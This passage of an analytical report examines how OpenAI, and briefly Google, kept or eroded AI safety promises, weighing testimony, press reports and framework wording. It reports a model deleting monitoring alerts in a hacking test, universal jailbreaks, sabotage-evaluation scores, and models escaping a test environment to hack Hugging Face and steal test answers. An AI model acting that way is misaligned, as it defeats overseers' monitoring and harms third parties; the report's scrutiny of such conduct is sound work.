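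Hermle and Leicht deserve credit for putting their forecast in writing, but it has no deadline, and a policy that survives may not have become inconvenient yet. Breaking a public promise also harms a company, for example by damaging the trust of staff, customers and regulators, and the harm sometimes outweighs the gain. The forecast becomes testable if a policy counts as inconvenient once it has caused the company a documented loss on a known date. A company that took such a loss and kept its commitment would then be a counter-example.

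### Honest revision and vague rules

A company may also weaken a rule because it has learned something. If so, the new evidence should predate the change and concern the risk itself, and experts with no stake in the company should find it persuasive. The company should also tighten rules about as readily as it loosens them when the evidence points that way. A series of revisions that all loosened the rules, each shortly before a launch, would be hard to explain as learning.

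Some commitments may always have been too ambiguous to break. If so, readers with no stake in the matter should disagree about what the text requires, and the company should have interpreted it the same way before a particular model made that interpretation useful. OpenAI, for example, defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling the wording of its own framework "ambiguous". Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

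Vague wording and neutralization often go together. The PCAOB standard warns that managers may rationalize a false figure as an "aggressive rather than indefensible interpretation" of complex accounting rules. An unclear safety rule lets a manager excuse a breach in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know whether people inside the company had interpreted the rule more strictly before it became inconvenient.

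### Questions to ask about every case

Cases are comparable only if an investigator asks the same things about each:

- What exactly did the company promise? The wording in force on the day is what counts, so an archived copy is better than the current web page.
- What did the company do, and when? A late report, a missing report and a report on a different model are different failures.
- What dated evidence is there of pressure? A rival's launch the week before counts. A remark that the industry is competitive does not, because it would be true in any week.
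- Who could change the rule, and who could check whether the company followed it? The answer shows whether there was an opportunity, and whether anyone who objected had the power to stop the decision.
- Who gave what reason, and when? A reason from before the decision could have influenced it. One that appeared only after outsiders complained is more likely to be a defence.

### Which evidence counts for most

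A company's own publications are usually good evidence of what it promised and released. Its reasons are much harder to establish. Evidence about reasons falls roughly into this order, strongest first:

1. Internal documents from the time of the decision, and sworn testimony.
2. Formal documents that the company may have to answer for, such as system cards and regulatory filings.
3. Public accounts by named current or former employees.
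4. Anonymous accounts in the press, which are stronger when several sources agree independently.
5. Press statements and executives' interviews.

Internal documents are the best evidence of timing, because they record what people thought before they knew the outcome. Fortune (2026) describes texts from November 2023, when OpenAI's board had briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she answered that they were "very bad". She could easily have softened that answer in a later interview. The texts became public as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026.

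Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and the other side can question them, so testimony can reveal what press statements leave out. Musk's lawyers challenged Altman's credibility by citing testimony from former colleagues (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). In a video deposition, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

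Sworn witnesses can still be mistaken or have interests of their own. Murati now runs another AI company. Musk also owns a competitor, and OpenAI argued that his suit was mainly an attempt to undermine it, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected the suit, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Murati's account of the safety board was accurate.

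Press statements rank last as evidence because the company writes them for investors, regulators, customers and its own staff, usually after the decision. Agreement among several executives adds little, since they may have settled on the same reason beforehand. The PCAOB standard warns auditors about consistent but misleading explanations from more than one insider, and tells them to assume neither honesty nor dishonesty. Even sincere people may not know where their reasons came from, as most of Cressey's prisoners did not.

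A public reason may also fit several explanations equally well. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". That could be an accurate description of a race, a neutralization, or both. If 90% of companies in a real race would blame their rivals, and 80% of companies looking for an excuse would do the same, then hearing a company blame its rivals would shift the odds toward a real race by a factor of only 9 to 8.

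Statements that embarrass the speaker's own side deserve more weight. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. His statement is good evidence of the pressure but no evidence that it changed a decision, and he said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

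## OpenAI, 2022 to 2025: promised computing power and shortened safety testing

People who worked at OpenAI have revealed more about how it treats its safety promises than insiders at any rival. Several testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, a few publicly criticised the company when they resigned, and others spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts often overlap. In June 2025, two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a compilation that drew partly on press coverage and legal documents, according to Fortune (2025), so a claim that appears both there and in a newspaper may have only one source.

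### The promise of 20% of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company would dedicate "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Leike added on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

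The Superalignment team was gone within a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more capacity between budgets. Managers routinely refused the team's extra requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

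Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how it meant to calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team never learned this, and gave three possibilities. If the computing power secured by July 2023 is 100 units, the possibilities work out roughly as follows.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
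| Most of it at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

If OpenAI owed the team 20% every year, it broke the promise in the first year. If it owed 5% a year, whether it kept the promise depends on how much computing power the team received, and nobody has published that figure. If it could wait until the end of the period to deliver, it has until July 2027. The amount promised also stayed fixed while OpenAI kept buying chips, so on any of these readings it would have been a shrinking share of the company's total.

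Sutskever and Leike did not reserve the computing power for their own team. They called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. However, they described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safe. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Under that wording, OpenAI could count the work on current models. Altman's version might still amount to more computing power, because he did not limit the 20% to what the company had secured by July 2023.

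### How the Superalignment team ended

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, and moved its work into broader research efforts (Goldman, 2024). Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) cites a former researcher who said that by August nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person, had left.

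Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said they wanted to concentrate on testing models in development rather than on theories about future ones. That strategy is reasonable, and many safety researchers would agree with it. But Altman and Brockman announced it after the team had gone, and it does not explain why managers had refused the team's requests for months.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's brief removal in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the shortage had begun at the outset, in which case the boardroom crisis may have worsened it but did not cause it.

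Leike joined Anthropic later that month and Sutskever founded a competing laboratory, so both have had reasons to think badly of OpenAI. Two years later, Sutskever still said under oath that the team's work was the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

### Disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board whose job was to review new models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Altman and the directors had several disputes about whether models had gone through the safety board.

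The earliest cases date from late 2022. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that no review had taken place beforehand. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in Musk's lawsuit. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes it as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.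 Because Microsoft ran the test, OpenAI's own failure was mainly that it did not supervise the test adequately or tell its directors about it. According to Hagey, the directors found out from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

The dispute with the best evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Harrison Dupré reports that, by Murati's sworn account, Altman wrongly said the lawyers had exempted the model from review. Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever also covered the episode, with screenshots, in a section of a 52-page memo to the independent directors.

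The memo does not independently confirm Murati's account, because she supplied the screenshots. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer in an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever conceded that he had never checked the story with Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute. Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

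Murati's testimony is firsthand. She now runs a competing company, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She therefore seems unlikely to have invented a complaint against him at the time. Her testimony supports the claim that Altman misdescribed the legal advice, but it does not show that OpenAI released the model without a review, which Musk's lawyers alleged. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert on nonprofits, whom the lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that no board should accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the allegation was true.

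Even a full review might have been of little use. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### A week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It launched GPT-4o, a major release covered by the framework, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that staff had fitted the framework's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Employees were invited to a launch party before the tests began. One insider told the paper, "We basically failed at the process."

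Another employee, from the team responsible for the tests, said a week had been enough to finish them but called the timing "squeezed". The employee added that the company was rethinking its approach. A spokeswoman said the launch had been stressful for staff but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety.

The Wall Street Journal gave a harsher account in September 2024. It reported that the safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Executives wanted to launch before Google's event. A later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs.

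OpenAI's system card, published in August, almost three months after the launch, rated the model's persuasive writing as barely "medium" risk, which was low enough for release under the framework. More than 100 outside testers had also been testing versions of GPT-4o since early March. The single week covered only the framework's own tests, so GPT-4o had more testing than the headlines suggested.

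The framework required OpenAI to run the tests but set no minimum time for them, so OpenAI arguably kept its promise by running them in a week. The short schedule reduced the chance of finding mistakes before the launch, and the persuasion result suggests that there was at least one.

### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only after two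 months.

The report also said that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released, a problem that more time alone would not solve. The company answered that the two were "basically identical". On the shorter schedule, it said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that it had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published on 15 April, the day before it released its next major model, o3. METR noted that it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time.

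The six months in 2023, the week in 2024 and the few days in 2025 measure different things, so they don't form a single downward trend. OpenAI used the six months partly to train GPT-4 to behave better. The week for GPT-4o covered one set of internal tests, and the few days in 2025 were how long some testers had with a model. Automation also saves time, at least on tests that a program can score. It helps much less with the slow, open-ended testing through which testers found abilities in GPT-4 after two months.

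Competition was intense. In February Altman had said that OpenAI would not sell o3 separately. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong rival model, in late March, and on 4 April Altman announced that OpenAI would release o3 after all. He attributed the change to difficulties in putting together its successor, GPT-5. The timing is consistent with a response to Google but doesn't prove that it was one.

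### The exit agreements

Outsiders could not check how many chips the Superalignment team had or observe the tests of GPT-4o. They depended on former employees, and OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged those people from talking. Kahn reports that departing staff who refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company would lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Those who signed could still lose it later if they criticised OpenAI or even acknowledged that the clause existed.

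For many employees, the equity was worth more than everything else they owned. Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. All of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, and some said this was because they feared losing their equity.

The exit agreements made it less risky for OpenAI to let its safety commitments erode. A manager who refuses computing power to a safety team runs less risk if the team's former members cannot say so in public. The agreements did not cause the refusals, and Leike still criticised the company openly. But ten months passed between the promise of computing power and the first detailed report that OpenAI had not delivered it, and that report came out a few days after the agreements became a scandal.

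The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed", and would fix the paperwork. He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, but the threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity and carried Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from the promise not to criticise it, unless that promise was mutual.

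Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on 4 June 2024 warning about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*). They also objected to confidentiality agreements and asked for protection for employees who raise concerns.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that staff had been able to disagree openly until the dismissals and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak out. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

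### Which reasons came before the decisions

For most of these decisions, the only public justifications date from after the event.

| Decision | Reason recorded before | Reason given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing computing power, 2023–24 | None public | Safety work should focus on models in development; the 20% covers the whole company |
| Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review, 2023 | The lawyers had said it did not (Altman, by Murati's account) | None public |
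| Testing GPT-4o in a week, 2024 | Staff expected the model to pass | The tests were sufficient |
| Cutting test times, by 2025 | None public | Automation had made testing faster |
| Restricting criticism by former staff | None public | Altman did not know about the equity clause |

Altman's remark about the lawyers came at the right time to be a neutralization, and he had the power to act on it. If he knew the remark was false, he was deceiving a colleague to get past a check, which he could do without believing any excuse himself. If he had misunderstood the lawyers, it was a mistake. The remark would fit Sykes and Matza's theory well only if he half-believed a convenient reading of what the lawyers had said, and Murati's testimony cannot show what he believed.

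The expectation that GPT-4o would pass its safety tests resembles a denial of injury. However, The Washington Post attributed that expectation to employees who disliked the rush and did not set the launch date. Nobody has published a message in which the people who set the date explained why a week of testing would be enough.

Altman accepted the general principle in private at least once. In June 2015 he wrote to Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement" for the laboratory they were planning, in an email that The Verge (2026) lists among the trial exhibits. Neutralization theory would predict such a statement from someone who later made exceptions. But Altman was also trying to recruit Musk, who was known for worrying about AI, so he had a reason to write it whether or not he believed it.

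Altman testified at the trial that a for-profit company was the only way to pay for safe AI, Axios reported. That argument could be used to justify almost any decision that favoured products. Campbell agreed under cross-examination that commercial AI products needed enormous computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman's argument may justify OpenAI's structure, but it doesn't explain why a company with that much computing power had so little to spare for Superalignment.

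Competition explains the shortened testing of GPT-4o better than these justifications do. OpenAI knew the date of a rival's event, launched the model a day earlier, and compressed the tests to do so. In the case of the promised computing power, the change in who could object is more striking than any change in competition. Sutskever was no longer in the office, and two of the directors who had dismissed Altman had left the board. Campbell testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". This fits the fraud triangle's condition of opportunity, but the triangle as a whole can't be tested without evidence of what the managers told themselves.

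The shorter tests of 2025 might reflect the normalization of deviance. In 2024 an OpenAI employee said that squeezing testing into a week was something to rethink. A year later, with no visible disaster in between, the company described even shorter periods as a good balance. Yet some testers told a newspaper that the pace was reckless. If OpenAI's standard had slipped, it had slipped further among the managers who set the schedule than among the testers.

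## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: the competitor clause and the GPT-5.3-Codex release

In April 2025, when a reporter asked OpenAI about its shorter tests, the company pointed to the new version of its Preparedness Framework. The first version, which OpenAI (2023) called "a living document", dated from December 2023. The second version changed which dangers the company tests for and what it has to do when it finds one.

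### What changed between 2023 and 2025

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Hacking; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower with safeguards in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model |
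| Evidence for safeguards | The same ability tests, run again on the safeguarded model | A report assessing each safeguard |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements |

The new condition for release gives OpenAI more discretion because the company decides what counts as sufficient. Under the old condition, outsiders could compare a published score with a fixed limit. Still, OpenAI had a good reason for calling the old method "flawed". A model that refuses dangerous requests will get a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if an attacker could quickly get past the refusals.

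OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a category in which a later analysis had found that GPT-4o exceeded the company's internal standard. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he pointed out that the Critical level in the framework's first version had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests.

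The new version required more in one area, the danger that a model used by OpenAI's own staff might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment, but described the safeguards sections as too loose to amount to much of a commitment. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about this new requirement.

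### The competitor clause

In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post announcing the second version, the company wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The framework attaches four conditions. OpenAI must:

- rigorously confirm that a rival has done this;
- judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
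- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The argument for it is that safeguards achieve less when a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival's unguarded model raises the chance of a catastrophic attack in some period from 1% to 10%, and OpenAI would add half a percentage point by loosening its own safeguards. OpenAI might reasonably call that increase small. But if nine other developers reasoned the same way and each added half a point, the chance would rise to 15%, although none had made a meaningful difference alone.

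The fourth condition limits the damage by requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer that prompted the change. But that developer's safeguards could be very weak, and the clause does not require OpenAI to restore its earlier safeguards if the rival strengthens its own.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and any public evidence of how well those companies safeguard them, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause's four conditions don't apply to that judgment. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make a release look acceptable without any public notice that OpenAI had relaxed its standards.

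The clause resembles the excuse that one person's restraint achieves nothing unless everybody joins in. Unlike most excuses, it was published, along with its limits, before anyone needed it. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards and met all four conditions, it would be using an exception in its own rule, as a person who pleads self-defence uses an exception in the criminal law. If it claimed the exception without meeting the conditions, it would be neutralizing the rule.

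### The Safety Advisory Group and who can overrule it

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on releases to the chief executive. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI must document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and recommendations, except where the information is very sensitive.

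The group cannot veto a release. The leadership that can overrule it also appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. To prevent delay, leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. The group is also supposed to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

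The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but it has to learn of a problem first. Several earlier disputes at OpenAI were about what Altman had told the directors.

The leadership's position counts as opportunity in the fraud triangle, even under the narrow definition. An advisory group can still matter if its members are willing to object and the leadership fears the consequences of overruling them. By OpenAI's account, the group agreed with the company's position on GPT-5.3-Codex, so the leadership had no objection to overrule.

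### The first model rated High for hacking

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, on 5 February 2026. Anthropic released the model's main competitor, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same day. Altman announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the framework (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the preset thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. The model improved most in simulated attacks on whole computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.

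In one scenario, the model set off so many alarms that the exercise stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, and deleted the alerts. The testers had told the model to attack, so this isn't evidence of bad intentions, but it shows why OpenAI had linked hacking to misalignment in its framework. A model this skilled might be able to switch off the systems that monitor it.

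OpenAI did add safeguards against customers misusing the model. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests, required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity, and initially kept the model out of its API, the service other companies use to build on its models. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, and found six that worked completely. OpenAI decided that these should not block the release because other layers of protection remained. The UK AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

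### The missing safeguards against misalignment

The allegation against OpenAI concerned its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High hacking ability.

| | Framework, April 2025 | What OpenAI reported doing | OpenAI's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | High hacking ability and large-scale internal use | Treated the model as High and monitored all internal use through its standard Codex tools | The model must also have long-range autonomy |
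| Protection required | Safeguards against misalignment at the High standard | Monitoring after the fact, which it said would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report | Not required for this model |
| Evidence about autonomy | Tests showing that a model cannot act autonomously are one way to satisfy the rule | Substitute tests, because it had no robust ones | The substitutes and expert judgment found no long-range autonomy |

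In the framework, long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The rule could be read as covering every model with High hacking ability, but the company had meant it to apply only when that ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

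The phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to get past its controls could stop the company from tracking other dangers. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, does not mention autonomy. OpenAI limits the rule to its stated purpose, which is a respectable way to interpret a text, since the safeguard has less to protect against if a model cannot act for long on its own.

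An appendix to the framework is harder to reconcile with this reading. It lists the claims a company could make to show that it has met the misalignment standard, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. The supporting evidence would be tests of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could therefore have complied with the framework as written by proving that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. Under its later reading, OpenAI did not have to prove this, and it could not easily have done so without robust tests.

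### How autonomous was the model?

One of OpenAI's substitute tests was TerminalBench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, up from 64% for its predecessor. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that had early access, saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

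The best evidence for OpenAI comes from Irregular, a security laboratory that tested the model on multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of the scenarios. The model often found a way in, but it lost track of the attack between stages and failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. These tests are close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, so OpenAI may well have been right about the model.

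Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found few signs that the model deceived people without being told to. But when told to sabotage AI research, the model did much better than its predecessor, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66. OpenAI's safety argument about autonomy relied mainly on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo warned that such gains might weaken any argument of that kind.

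Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had applied two standards. It treated the model as High capability for hacking because it could not rule that out, a decision he praised. It had no robust test for autonomy either, but it assumed the model lacked that ability. He argued that OpenAI should have treated the model as autonomous until it could show otherwise, which would have required the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

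### The Midas Project's allegation and California's response

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI within days of breaking both its framework and California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January and carries fines. The group argued that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). He said the law requires little more than that a company choose its own safety plan, follow it, and be honest about it.

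OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process, and that experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had judged that it lacked long-range autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz also thought the wording was clear and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework. He reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had looked into the matter separately and found the company's explanations unconvincing. Mowshowitz added that the law exposed OpenAI to punishment for having made a relatively good promise and for being candid about its monitoring.

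The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In late May, OpenAI published a separate framework for the California law, SB 53, so it could now answer a similar allegation by arguing that the law does not require it to follow the Preparedness Framework. In August, the company urged California to add stricter rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This fits the race explanation, which predicts that developers will support rules that also bind their rivals.

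### Was the wording honestly ambiguous?

If the framework's wording were honestly ambiguous, disinterested readers should disagree about it, and OpenAI's interpretation should have been used before the dispute. Neither is evident here. The known outside readers rejected OpenAI's interpretation, but they were not a neutral sample. The Midas Project and Encode campaign for stronger AI rules, and Adler had left the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is better evidence because it responded to the framework's publication, long before the dispute. It described hacking as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, which fits the critics' reading but does not address whether autonomy was also necessary.

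OpenAI cited no earlier document giving its interpretation, either in the system card or in its reply to Nolan. It might not have had one, because no previous model had reached High for hacking and the question had never come up. People who write a rule sometimes don't notice that its wording differs from what they meant. So OpenAI may have been sincere about its intention, even though the critics have the better reading of the text.

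### Was it a neutralization?

Neutralization would mean that people at OpenAI accepted the rule but persuaded themselves that it did not cover this model. The timing is consistent with that, because the justification appeared in the system card on the day of release, before the Midas Project complained, so OpenAI did not invent it to answer critics. The company also continued to endorse the purpose of the safeguards and said it was speeding up work on them. It had compared its monitoring with the standard for a Safeguards Report, which suggests that somebody had at least considered whether the requirement applied.

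OpenAI also had a motive, because restricting the model inside the company would have slowed the engineers who were using early versions to debug the model's training and manage its launch. Altman called it "amazing to watch" how much the model had sped up work on its own release. Anthropic released a rival model the same day, so a slower schedule could have hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

The system card's note about ambiguity is stronger evidence against deliberate concealment than against neutralization. A company that wanted to hide a breach could have left the note out, which would have weakened outsiders' case. A person who has neutralized a rule has no reason to hide breaking it, because doing so no longer seems wrong. Internal messages from late 2025 could help settle the matter. Neutralization would become much more likely if they showed staff treating the safeguards as mandatory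 until the launch approached, and much less likely if they showed that the people who wrote the framework were describing the narrower rule in early 2025.

OpenAI did not use the competitor clause in its defence. Doing so would have required a public adjustment and evidence about a rival's safeguards, while reinterpreting the rule only required OpenAI to state what it had meant.

### Was it a drafting fault that OpenAI later corrected?

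OpenAI promised in February to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. It could have done so before the release, since amendments go through the same leadership that approves models. In May, OpenAI said the framework was still the "foundation" of its approach, and it does not appear to have published a third version. The wording may still have been a drafting error, but OpenAI has been slow to make the correction that would support this explanation.

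The missing safeguard has become more important since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quotes Johnston asking "where are the safeguards now", since a model with High hacking ability and evident autonomy would need them even under OpenAI's interpretation. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

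Several experts told Nolan that the models had also reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed, but conceded that the wording was debatable. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified. Even critics who found the February rule clear therefore accept that other parts of the framework are ambiguous.

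In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, and it also paused a training run that month. By late August it was rewriting its safety rules because of an earlier breakout by its agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

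## Google: late safety reports and the withdrawn weapons pledge

Google released powerful models without a safety report in March 2025 and again in February 2026, so critics at first had only its press statements to examine. OpenAI, by contrast, published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex the day it released the model, which let critics check its reasoning in detail. In February 2025, Google also withdrew an earlier promise not to build AI for weapons.

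### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives before its model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", TIME reported. On 2 April a spokesperson said a safety report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

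| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, without a card | 0 |
| 16 April | A short model card with a brief section on safety tests | 22 |
| 28 April | A 17-page update with results of specific tests for dangerous abilities | 34 |
| Late June | A longer technical report | About 90 |

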